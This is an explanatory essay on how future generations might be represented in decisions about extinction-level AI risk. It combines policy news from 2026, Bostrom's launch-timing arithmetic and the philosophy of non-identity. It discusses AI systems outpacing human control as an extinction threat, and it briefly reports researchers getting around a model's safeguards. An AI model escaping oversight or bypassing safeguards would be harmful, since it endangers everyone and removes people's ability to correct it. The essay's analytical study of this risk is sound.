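# Representing future generations in decisions about extinction-level AI risk

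## Who decides about extinction-level AI risk, and who is absent

Representing future generations means giving people who do not yet exist some weight or voice in decisions that living people make. Israel, Hungary and Wales have each set up a public office to do this, and UN member states adopted a declaration on future generations in 2024. Decisions about advanced AI are unusual because a wrong choice could prevent those generations from ever existing.

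Extinction-level AI risk is the chance that an AI system, or somebody's misuse of one, ends humanity, so that no later generations exist. Broadly, either developers might lose control of a system more capable than they are, or a person or state might use a system as a tool, for example to design a biological weapon. AI experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranked the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

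Extinction differs in kind from a disaster that leaves survivors. A catastrophe that killed nine people in ten would still leave about 800 million, roughly the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century. They could have children, rebuild, find out what went wrong and write rules to prevent it from happening again. Much of safety regulation developed this way, in response to accidents. Extinction would leave nobody to rebuild or learn, and nobody can estimate its probability from past cases. People therefore have to set any limit on the risk in advance, using argument and indirect evidence.

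Officials now speak openly about the danger, though not in numbers. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read to a parliamentary committee from a letter by the directors of the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies and tests advanced AI. The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The passage concerns loss of control and "harm", of which extinction is only the most extreme form. In the same week an interviewer asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about an expert who had said that the possibility of human extinction kept her up at night. He answered, "I'm incredibly worried about it" (LBC, *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*).

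Neither man offered a probability, but people inside the companies have. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that AI could pose a species-ending risk within ten years. As worded, this is vaguer than a greater than 10% chance of extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke in 2025 of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes with survivors. Both numbers are personal judgements, and nobody has a good way to check them.

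### Who decides in late 2026

AI developers make most of the decisions about extinction-level risk. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and each applies its own safety rules. Inc. Russia, summarising the British institute's letter, reported that developers decide how much danger is acceptable in their own products and that outsiders often cannot check whether they stay within that limit. The companies also use their strongest models internally for months before any public release, and they may never release some of them. A government may therefore first hear about a system long after the company decided to build it.

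On the day Burnham spoke, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He would extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and imposed a 14-day wait before its researchers may use a newly trained model to work on later ones, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay. The delay is a real competitive sacrifice because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but the company's leaders made the decision and can reverse it.

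Amodei set out his reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI systems, so developing them is not a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was not possible. That promise may well be sincere, but it leaves the judgement to the firm itself. Amodei does not defend this as a permanent arrangement, and he wants laws that would require outside testing and block the most capable models where safety has not kept up.

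Governments can overrule AI developers. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic said the order forced it to withdraw both models from all users immediately. The administration lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Officials were worried about hacking, not extinction, but a government could force a model off the market just as quickly over extinction risk.

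The American government more often asks for cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 lets federal officials vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees. In September, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on audits and internal controls. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Several bills are circulating in Congress, including one from Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently ban superintelligence (AI more capable than any human). In early December, lawmakers had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s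 worst harms* (2026).

Britain's institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, by the figures in the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But it is a research organisation inside a government department, with no authority over developers, and it relies on them for access. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell. The institute's next step is a set of draft industry standards, which are also voluntary, and Burnham hopes for an agreement among the G20 governments in November 2027.

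Many people outside the companies have some way to be heard. Anthropic has had public shareholders since 19 November. American voters, 64% of whom told pollsters in September that AI was developing too fast, can vote on that view. In October Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", which will reach out to consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). All of these groups are made up of people alive today. Some churches or charities would probably take up the cause of later generations, but nobody on the list has a duty to. Most people now living in other countries have no vote either, but their governments can complain on their behalf.

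### The terms

Future generations are people who do not yet exist, a definition the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) also uses. The term therefore excludes children alive today. Campaigners often mention the two groups together, but their positions are very different because children have parents now and will have votes later.

Someone has moral standing if others must weigh their interests. Doctors must take a newborn's pain into account, for example, even though she cannot ask them to. Someone has political standing if they have a voice in a decision, like a resident who speaks at a public hearing about a new road. Someone has legal standing if they can bring a case in court or have it brought for them, like a child who is injured by a careless driver and sues through an adult. A person can have one kind of standing without another. A foreign resident can sue her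 landlord but usually cannot vote in a national election. So one can consistently think that unborn people have moral standing and that no judge should hear a case in their name.

A proxy is a living person or body whose job is to speak or act for people who cannot do so themselves, such as a court-appointed guardian for a patient in a coma. A proxy with advisory power can give opinions and demand reasons, like a safety inspector who writes a report on a building site. A proxy with suspensive power can halt or delay a decision, like an inspector who can close the site until the scaffolding is safe.

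The usual democratic argument for giving outsiders a voice is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. For example, villagers downstream of a proposed dam should have a say even if the dam is across a border. The principle supports giving future generations a say only if it also covers people not yet born, such as the villagers' great-grandchildren.

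Two ways of valuing outcomes divide the philosophical debate. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and in the form that matters most for extinction only people who exist already count. On an impersonal view, the loss of future lives worth living is bad even though nobody is left to suffer it. Suppose that a painless virus made everyone infertile, and that the last generation lived out long and comfortable lives. On the person-affecting view this is bad only so far as it makes living people's lives worse, through loneliness, say, or the lack of anyone to nurse them in old age. On the impersonal view the absence of everybody who would have come afterwards is a further loss, and perhaps much the larger one. (The person-affecting view also runs into the non-identity problem: it is hard to say that a choice harms people who owe their existence to it.)

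The choice between these views affects the acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of extinction at which a given view still favours going ahead. Similarly, a patient who would accept an operation with up to a 5% chance of killing her, but no higher, has a threshold of 5%. If she has small children and counts their loss as well as her own, her threshold will be lower.

### Why extinction is the hard case

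A commissioner for future generations who objects to a badly designed nuclear waste store speaks for people who will exist whether or not she succeeds. If she fails, some of the people living near the site in 2090 will fall ill, and they will be able to say that others should have listened to her. Suppose she instead objects to the training of an AI system because it might end humanity. If she succeeds, the people she speaks for will be born, but if she fails and the system does end humanity, none of them will ever exist.

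Nobody can check the work of a proxy for future generations. A guardian who neglects a child may one day have to answer to the adult the child becomes, but if a proxy did too little to prevent extinction, the people she failed would never exist to hold her to account. If she was too alarmist and blocked a safe system, depriving the living of years of useful medicine, people born later might never find out.

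A representative of future generations may also not represent anybody when the issue is extinction. A sceptic with a person-affecting view will argue that nobody is worse off for never being born, so she has no one to represent. A defender with an impersonal view can reply that the loss is enormous regardless of who bears it. That may be right, but it is a claim about the value of the future, and defending a value is not obviously the same as representing people.

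When extinction is likely, a proxy for future generations is surely redundant, because extinction would kill the living too and they have every reason to oppose it themselves. When the probability is low, the interests of living and future people differ. Amodei began as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected his own family, and he went into AI because he thought it would speed up that work. Someone dying of such a disease could reasonably accept a small chance of extinction in exchange for a cure within five years. A person born in 2090 would get the cure anyway, provided that research continued at a slower pace and humanity survived, so a delay would do her little harm. Her proxy might not always ask for delay, though. If Amodei is right that careful developers who stop will hand the lead to careless ones, a faithful proxy might want the careful ones to continue.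 But the proxy would not accept a risk to all later generations for a benefit that only the present one needs in a hurry.

How much does the acceptable level of risk fall once future people count? Can people who may never exist have a claim against extinction? If they can't, a proxy might still speak for them about pollution or debt, but would need some other mandate to speak about extinction. If they can, who could speak for people unable to choose a spokesperson, and will any court let somebody sue on their behalf? Wales has a commissioner who advises and reports, Hungary and Israel created offices with stronger powers that did not last, and the UN declaration came with a proposal for an envoy. How much did any of these change? Do living people decide differently when asked to decide as if they were future people? What access, and what power to delay, would a proxy need to affect a decision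 like the one Anthropic took in November?

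## How counting future people changes the level of risk that looks acceptable

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is best known for arguing that preventing human extinction matters mostly because of all the people who could live later. In his 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he deliberately leaves those people out and asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, if the launch might kill them all. His answer is often "soon", even when the risk is very high. He writes his assumptions as short formulas, so it is easy to put future people back in and see how the answer changes.

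### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with advanced heart disease might die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will kill him within months. Bostrom argues that everyone now alive is in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest will die within decades. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might be able to cure ageing.

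Bostrom's simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average living person has about 40 years left. (Global life expectancy at birth is about 73, the median age is a little over 30, and Bostrom rounds the difference.) He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at around 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant risk, a person would live for 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years, on average.

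Call the probability that the launch kills everyone *x*. Launching then gives each person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching gives her 40. Launching is better when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%.

So someone who cared only about the length of her own life would take a gamble with a 97% chance of immediate death. The remaining 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives her 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 she has left.

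The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33%. The model also values the thousandth year of a life as much as the next one, though most people don't. As Bostrom points out, few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Some later versions of his model give extra years a diminishing value, which favors more caution for people alive now but doesn't change the overall results much. In an online discussion of the paper, he said the simple model is meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable.

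One critic in the same discussion drew on a footnote where Bostrom writes that the probability of extinction could be read more generally as the expected share of the population that the launch kills. In the simple model, then, a 97% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second outcome monstrous, but it would leave survivors, so anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the gamble is even worse. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that letting a technology proceed is not. That is a fair point about killing, but it doesn't refute the critic's comparison, because on a view that counts only existing people, it makes no difference whether anyone is left to carry on.

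### Waiting for a safer launch

Few people want to ban superintelligence for ever, so the more realistic question is when to launch it. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, each living person has a 1-in-40 chance of dying in each year before the launch, and each year of delay reduces the risk of extinction by a fixed proportion.

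The best launch date for the living then follows a simple rule, which one gets by rearranging Bostrom's formula. They should launch as soon as the remaining risk of extinction falls to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the living should launch when the risk reaches about 19%. Another year would remove almost two percentage points of risk, but the deaths during that year would cancel out the gain.

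These are some of the waiting times that Bostrom reports:

| Risk of extinction if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 6.8 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The model leaves out future people, which is clearest in the entry for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year. Waiting a century would cut the risk to about 18%, but nearly everyone now alive would be dead by then. The living therefore do better by accepting the 50% risk today, though someone due to be born in 150 years would want them to wait.

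People alive today would wait longer before launch if they cared less about distant years than near ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. They would also wait longer if ordinary medicine made large progress against ageing, because fewer of them would die before launch. Elderly and sick people should generally want an earlier launch than healthy young people, who have more time to wait for the risk to fall.

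Bostrom's more elaborate models assume that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of them, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

The timing model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, but only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, because most people are fairly young. At the real rate, if safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, people alive today should wait until the risk falls to about 6%. That threshold would rise during a long wait as today's population aged. Even people who cared only about themselves should therefore be quite a bit more patient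 than Bostrom's table suggests.

### Adding future people to the choice

Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for later work. The extension that follows is this reference's own arithmetic, and it uses his simplest model. Let *F*₀ be the number of years that future people would live if nobody ever launched superintelligence, divided by the number of people alive today. Let *F*₁ be the same number after a successful launch. Extinction would wipe out both the years of the living and the years of everyone later, so the acceptable-risk threshold becomes

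1 − (40 + *F*₀) / (1,400 + *F*₁).

Suppose there would be 1,000 future people for each person alive today. That is about eight trillion people, or today's population size sustained for about 73,000 years. If each of them would live 73 years with or without superintelligence, *F*₀ and *F*₁ are both 73,000 and the threshold is 1 − 73,040/74,400, or about 1.8%. Superintelligence would then greatly benefit people alive today, but future people would gain nothing from it and would never exist if it caused extinction.

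But superintelligence might also protect the future, for example by helping to prevent a nuclear war or stop an engineered pandemic. If such dangers would destroy a fifth of the expected future without it, *F*₀ falls to 58,400 and the threshold rises to about 21%.

Future people might also live longer. If they live 1,400 years after a successful launch and 73 years without one, *F*₁ is 1.4 million and the threshold is about 95%, almost as high as when only living people are counted.

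| Future people for each living person | AI changes nothing for them | Without AI, other dangers destroy a fifth of the future | They live 1,400 years with AI and 73 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 10 | 64% | 71% | 95% |
| 100 | 16% | 32% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 21% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.19% | 20% | 95% |

As the number of future people grows, the 40 and 1,400 years of the living hardly matter, and the threshold approaches 1 − *F*₀/*F*₁. It then depends almost entirely on how much better the long future would be with superintelligence than without it. Nobody knows this, and two people who both care deeply about later generations could reach thresholds of 1% and 95% because they expect different things of the technology. A proxy for future people would therefore not automatically vote against a launch. (Whether she should lean towards caution when she does not know is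 a question about her mandate.)

The 95% threshold, however, depends on the assumption that longer lives would not reduce the number of future people. If the Earth could support only a limited number of people at a time, each life of 1,400 years would replace about nineteen lives of 73 years. The total number of years lived would stay the same, and the threshold would drop back to 1.8%.

Comparing a launch with never launching also overstates the benefit of superintelligence to future people, because a later, safer launch would usually bring them the same long lives.

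### What a year's delay is worth

If the choice is instead between launching now and launching a year from now, what superintelligence would do for future people matters much less. This calculation starts from Bostrom's figure for daily deaths, but it too is not his.

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people would die during a one-year delay, or roughly 0.8% of those now alive. Even if a successful launch would have saved all of them immediately, an assumption that favors speed, the living should still want the delay if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If a year of testing would reduce the risk from 5% to 4%, for instance, waiting would be expected to save more of their lives than would be lost during the delay. If testing would reduce the risk only to 4.5%, they should prefer to launch now.

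If we also count future people, and assume that humanity would last another 10,000 years at its present size, a one-year delay would lose one year in 10,000 even if the year of waiting were worth nothing. A 0.01 percentage point cut in risk would be enough to justify it. The improvement from 5% to 4.5%, which was too small to justify the delay when we counted only living people, is fifty times the cut needed.

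The gap between 0.8 and 0.01 does not depend much on guesses about life after superintelligence. Even if the 62 million would each have lived another 1,400 years without crowding anyone else out, the break-even point would be only about 0.1 percentage points. A longer future for humanity would lower it further. If humanity could last a billion years at a constant size, a one-point cut in risk would be worth a delay of up to ten million years. Bostrom made this kind of argument in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). His new paper summarises it as the view that, on impersonal grounds, even very long delays can in theory be the best choice if they lower the risk of extinction.

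All of these figures are for the net effect of a delay, and a delay could make extinction more likely. Bostrom lists many ways a pause might backfire. It might hand the lead to less careful developers, or let computing power build up so that later progress is sudden and harder to control. It might also become a permanent ban, and future people would then lose whatever superintelligence could have done for them.

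For the living, a delay that makes them only slightly safer is not worth the deaths that occur during it. A proxy for future people would care mainly about whether the delay cut the risk at all. If Anthropic's two-month delay in training its next model put off a successful superintelligence by two months, it would need to cut the risk by about 0.13 percentage points to be worthwhile for the living, but by less than 0.002 points to be worthwhile for a future of 10,000 years. If the delay instead let a more careless company move ahead and so added 0.01 points of risk, the proxy should oppose it. The living could reasonably regard an effect of that size, in either direction, as too small to worry about.

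### How much to spend on making AI safer

In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. A family with a comfortable house gains little from a second one and should not risk its life for it. But Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also made people live longer. People would then be risking years of life partly to gain more years of life, which do not lose their value as quickly as extra money does.

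Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of "The AI Dilemma" adds the possibility of pausing to work on safety and of economic growth from sources other than AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk. This fits the arithmetic above, because both give people better options than AI now or no progress at all.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Jones starts from the value that American agencies already use for safety rules, about $10 million for each life saved. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year of the country's output per person. The United States lost about 4% of a year's output in reducing the spread of Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of people.

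In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years if nobody does anything about it. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. He calculates that the country should spend 15.8% of its output each year for the decade, even if it counts only people already alive.

He then adds one future generation as large as the present one. He counts each future life as worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, since a newborn has her whole life ahead of her. The best level of spending rises to 29.5% of output. The extra spending only cuts the remaining risk from 0.67% to 0.56%, because spending can eliminate at most half of the original 1% risk.

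Jones's inputs are guesses, as he acknowledges, so he also ran 10 million simulations with different values. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of output when only the living counted, and 18.4% when one future generation counted too. In a third of the simulations that counted only the living, the best choice was to spend nothing, usually because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. With the future generation included, that share fell to 15%. The finding that counting a future generation raises the best level of spending is more believable than the specific amounts. Nobody has shown that the world could usefully spend even 1% of its output on AI safety, or how much safety the money would buy.

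Counting all future generations instead of one could justify almost any sacrifice. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base their policy on the interests of everyone who might ever live, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from the people they serve now. They also point out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes than governments do today.

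A proxy for future generations who argued for more safety research would usually be asking for something the living should want anyway. She would more often have to argue against the living about when to launch, since some of them would lose too much by waiting.

### Does anyone really count only the living?

Bostrom's critics say that his choice to count only existing people decides the answer in advance. In the online discussion, one of them argued that governments are plainly not indifferent to extinction, since they plan decades ahead on climate change and make rules to keep nuclear waste sealed for centuries. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on these things than on comforts for the present population, and often leave later generations with heavy debts. He thinks "benefit existing citizens" is a bad description of what governments do, but "benefit all possible future people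 equally" is a worse one.

He is probably right about that, but it does little to defend his results, because the critic did not claim that governments weigh everyone equally. The early launch dates depend on giving future people no weight, and giving them even a fairly small weight changes the dates a lot. Another participant in the discussion suggested testing this by supposing that living people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone who comes later. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the launch date then moves from 8 months away to almost 11 years away, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 6%, by this reference's calculation from Bostrom's formula. A tenth is a real sacrifice, and nobody knows whether most people would make it.

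Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, goes further in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). He calls Bostrom's statement that his paper takes only one perspective a "deniability clause". He complains that Bostrom can publish a case for rushing and then say he was only working out what follows from a particular view. Häggström thinks a writer is responsible for which half of an analysis he publishes first, since the other half might come too late.

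Some of this is unfair. The limitation is in the paper's subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, and Bostrom has said that he does not hold the view all things considered, but thinks it deserves a hearing as one part of a more complicated ethics. Yet in his conclusion he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without qualification. A minister who read only that page could easily miss that the analogy considers only people who already exist.

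Häggström also objects that the model measures people's welfare and mostly ignores their preferences. Bostrom considers that a grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but he thinks this roughly cancels out because young people care about their elders too. Häggström answers that he cares about people who are not yet born, and they cannot care about him in return. He suspects that most people would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe. This is a guess without survey data behind it, but the 97% figure isn't evidence of what people want either.

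In 2013 Bostrom argued that, assuming the future could hold ten quadrillion people, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström wrote in a 2016 book that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking this literally. A government that did might sacrifice millions of living people for a reduction in risk too small to detect.

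Häggström thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and he faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent. The surgery analogy is weakest here, because a heart patient decides for himself and risks only his own life. A world vote would meet this objection for the living. But many voters would be old or seriously ill and could reasonably want to hurry, and nobody born after the launch would have a vote.

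## Whether people who may never exist can have a claim against extinction

The thresholds above count each future person's years toward a total. A proxy speaks on behalf of future people, so she must also be able to say that extinction would wrong them, or at least go against their interests. Many philosophers think that nobody can truthfully say this about people who will never be born.

### A claim needs a claimant

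A person can have a claim against a decision only if they stand to lose something by it. Suppose a company trains an AI system that might end humanity. If humanity ends, no later people will exist to have lost anything, and if it survives, the later people who exist will not have suffered extinction. So it seems that no future person could have a claim against the decision to train the system.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns developed this argument carefully in 2017, using T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Whether someone could reasonably reject a rule depends on the burdens it would put on her. Scanlon counts only the reasons that individuals have on their own behalf, so nobody can object that a rule would make the universe a poorer place. If a rule permits people not to create a certain child, and they don't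 create her, she never exists, so she bears no burden and has no ground for rejecting the rule. Finneron-Burns adds, following Rivka Weinberg, that existing is not itself one of a person's interests, because people must exist before they can have interests.

One reply is that we can wrong people without harming them. A drunk driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody has still wronged the children. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, credit Rahul Kumar with applying this thought to people who never exist. Perhaps developers who gamble with humanity's future wrong later people even if humanity survives. A woman born in 2090 could object that the developers had no right to take a risk that could have prevented her birth. But she might never have been born if they had waited, which weakens her complaint.

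### Who will be born, and whether anyone will

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that which people come to exist depends on when their parents conceive. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, you would never have existed, though you might have had a brother or sister with your name. Almost anything can change the timing. Parfit asked how many people could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Superintelligence would probably change people's jobs, homes and partners at least as much as railways did, so nearly everyone born a few generations after its arrival would never have existed if it had arrived at a different time.

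The ordinary idea that a bad choice must be bad for somebody is hard to apply when the choice affects who will exist. Parfit imagined a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives him a bad start in life. If she had waited a few years, she could have given a child a better start, but it would have been a different child. Her actual son has a life worth living, and he cannot say that waiting would have been better for him. Most people who consider the case still think she should have waited. Parfit's non-identity problem is the difficulty of explaining why.

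The nonidentity problem also arises for whole societies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes another of Parfit's examples, in which a community uses up its natural resources, lives slightly better for two centuries and leaves everyone afterwards much worse off. If the community had conserved its resources, people would have met and conceived at different times, and none of those poorer people would have been born. Depletion is therefore worse for none of them, provided their lives are worth living. Parfit thought it would be best, if possible, to hide this conclusion from the officials who decide on nuclear power, because they would be more likely to choose well if they falsely believed that a risky policy was against the interests of the people it eventually killed.

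The woman born in 2090 is in the same position. The reckless choice gave her a good chance of existing, and the cautious one would have given her almost none.

Parfit distinguished choices that change only who will live, like the girl's, from choices that change how many will live, like extinction. For choices like hers, he suggested that if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who do live are worse off than those who would have lived. This principle explains why the girl should have waited, but it does not apply to extinction, where one outcome contains trillions of later people and the other contains none. The non-identity problem concerns a real person who has a poor life but no obvious complaint. Extinction leaves no such person, so a solution to that problem may not help.

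### Claims that depend on being born

The safest response is to give up claims against extinction but keep future people's other claims. People born in 2090 will have interests once they exist, and those interests can give us duties now. Parfit imagined someone leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. He thought it made no moral difference that the child did not yet exist when the glass was left. Such claims depend on the person coming to exist, just as a builder owes safe stairs to whoever eventually lives in a house but owes nothing to tenants who never arrive.

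The narrowest person-affecting view, which Bostrom uses to calculate launch dates for superintelligence, gives weight only to people alive now. It would permit leaving broken glass in a wood even if the glass would later injure a child not yet born. Hardly anyone would accept this view as the whole of morality.

Conditional claims cover a lot of what could go wrong with AI. A government might use AI surveillance and automated police to make itself impossible to remove, so that people born centuries later would live under rules they could never change. Writers on AI risk call this lock-in. An engineered disease might also kill many people, persist in wild animals and return every few decades. The people living under such a government or with such a disease would exist and suffer, so a proxy could object on their behalf.

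She would still have to deal with the non-identity problem, since people born under a permanent dictatorship would owe their existence to the events that produced it. Some philosophers answer that a choice can wrong people without making them worse off. Gregory Kavka described a couple who conceive a child in order to sell him into slavery. The child may later find his life worth living, and he would never have existed without the sale, but his parents have plainly wronged him. On this approach, everyone who is born has a claim to a minimally decent life, and people wrong them by knowingly bringing about a world that denies it to them.

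Conditional claims give no reason to prevent extinction, and sometimes they count in its favour. Suppose a government must choose between an AI system with a 3% chance of causing a permanent dictatorship and one with a 3% chance of killing everyone. The dictatorship would wrong billions of future people, whereas extinction would leave no future people to wrong. A proxy who relied only on conditional claims would have to recommend the system that might kill everyone, even if most people under the dictatorship would be glad to be alive.

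### A claim to be created

Beard and Kaczmarek think people who may never exist can have a stronger claim. They start from Parfit's argument, published posthumously in 2017, that existing can be good for a person without being better for her than never existing. To call it better for her, we would have to compare her condition in both outcomes, and someone who never exists is in no condition, but to call it good for her we need only consider the outcome in which she lives. If we fail to create her, we pass over an outcome that would have been good for her, and Beard and Kaczmarek think we may owe her a justification for that.

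Finneron-Burns argues that if humanity goes extinct, the people who would have lived never exist and so have no complaint. Beard and Kaczmarek base their reasons against extinction on the world that could have existed instead, which would be full of people glad to be alive. The two sides disagree about whether a reason can count against a choice if that choice ensures that nobody will ever have the reason.

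Some people think that those who may never exist can have a claim against extinction. Their best argument starts from miserable lives. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create a child whose life would contain nothing but pain. So how good or bad a life would be can matter to whether we should create it, and it would be strange if only the bad counted. Finneron-Burns could answer that the suffering child would exist and could complain, while a happy child who is never conceived could not.

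That answer commits her to the asymmetry, the view that a life's expected misery is a strong reason not to create it, but its expected happiness is no reason to create it. Jan Narveson described the second half as favouring "making people happy" while being neutral about "making happy people". Most of us accept this in ordinary life. A couple who decide against children because they would rather travel do not wrong the cheerful son they might have had. If possible people had a claim to be created, the couple would apparently be wronging him.

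Johann Frick defends a related idea, the intuition of neutrality, in *On the survival of humanity* (2017). On this view, adding an extra person to the world makes it neither better nor worse in itself. Frick argues that the idea fits with the asymmetry, and he supports it with an example of John Broome's. When planners decide whether a safer road is worth the money, they count the people it would save but ignore the happiness of those people's descendants. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that planners ignore the descendants because they have no idea how those lives will go. Planners do count people who are not yet born when a project is meant to help them, as in research on inherited disabilities.

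Beard and Kaczmarek also suspect that the asymmetry partly reflects respect for parents, who should be free to decide for themselves whether to have children. If that is the source of the intuition, it is a poor guide to extinction, because humanity can survive another century without anyone bearing an unwanted child, as long as nobody kills everyone and people who want children can have them.

The asymmetry also has a disturbing result if it is taken as a complete account of why future lives matter. Suppose that eight trillion people will live in the future, and that one in a thousand of them will have a life so painful that it would have been better never to live it. That makes eight billion miserable lives. If those lives count against the future and the happy ones count for nothing, a painless end to humanity would be an improvement. Parfit called a conclusion of this kind absurd. A defender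 of the asymmetry could let happy lives cancel out miserable ones without giving anyone a reason to create happy lives. But a suffering person's complaint does not obviously go away because other people are happy.

Finneron-Burns also objects that if claims to exist weigh heavily, almost everything we do is wrong, because it prevents some possible people from being born. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that a claim to exist could be weaker in kind than the claim of someone who already exists, so that the living take priority.

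The priority of the living over possible future people is hard to set at a useful level. If the living always came first, claims to exist could only break ties, so they would never affect a decision about a launch that offered earlier cures to people now alive. If claims to exist merely counted for less, their number might make up for their lower weight. With a thousand future people for each living person, claims worth a thousandth as much would equal those of the living in total.

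Contractualists normally compare people's claims one at a time instead of adding them up. No possible person loses more through human extinction than through her parents' decision to stop at two children. So unless contractualists add claims up, a claim to be created cannot explain why extinction is worse than a couple's decision to have a small family.

It is also unclear who the claimants are. If humanity survives, accidents of timing will decide which of countless possible people are born, and each birth will rule out others. A proxy who said that her clients wanted to exist would have to admit that most of them could exist only if others did not. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that a contractualist may accept claims to exist, but that their arguments could not force her to.

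### A loss that wrongs nobody

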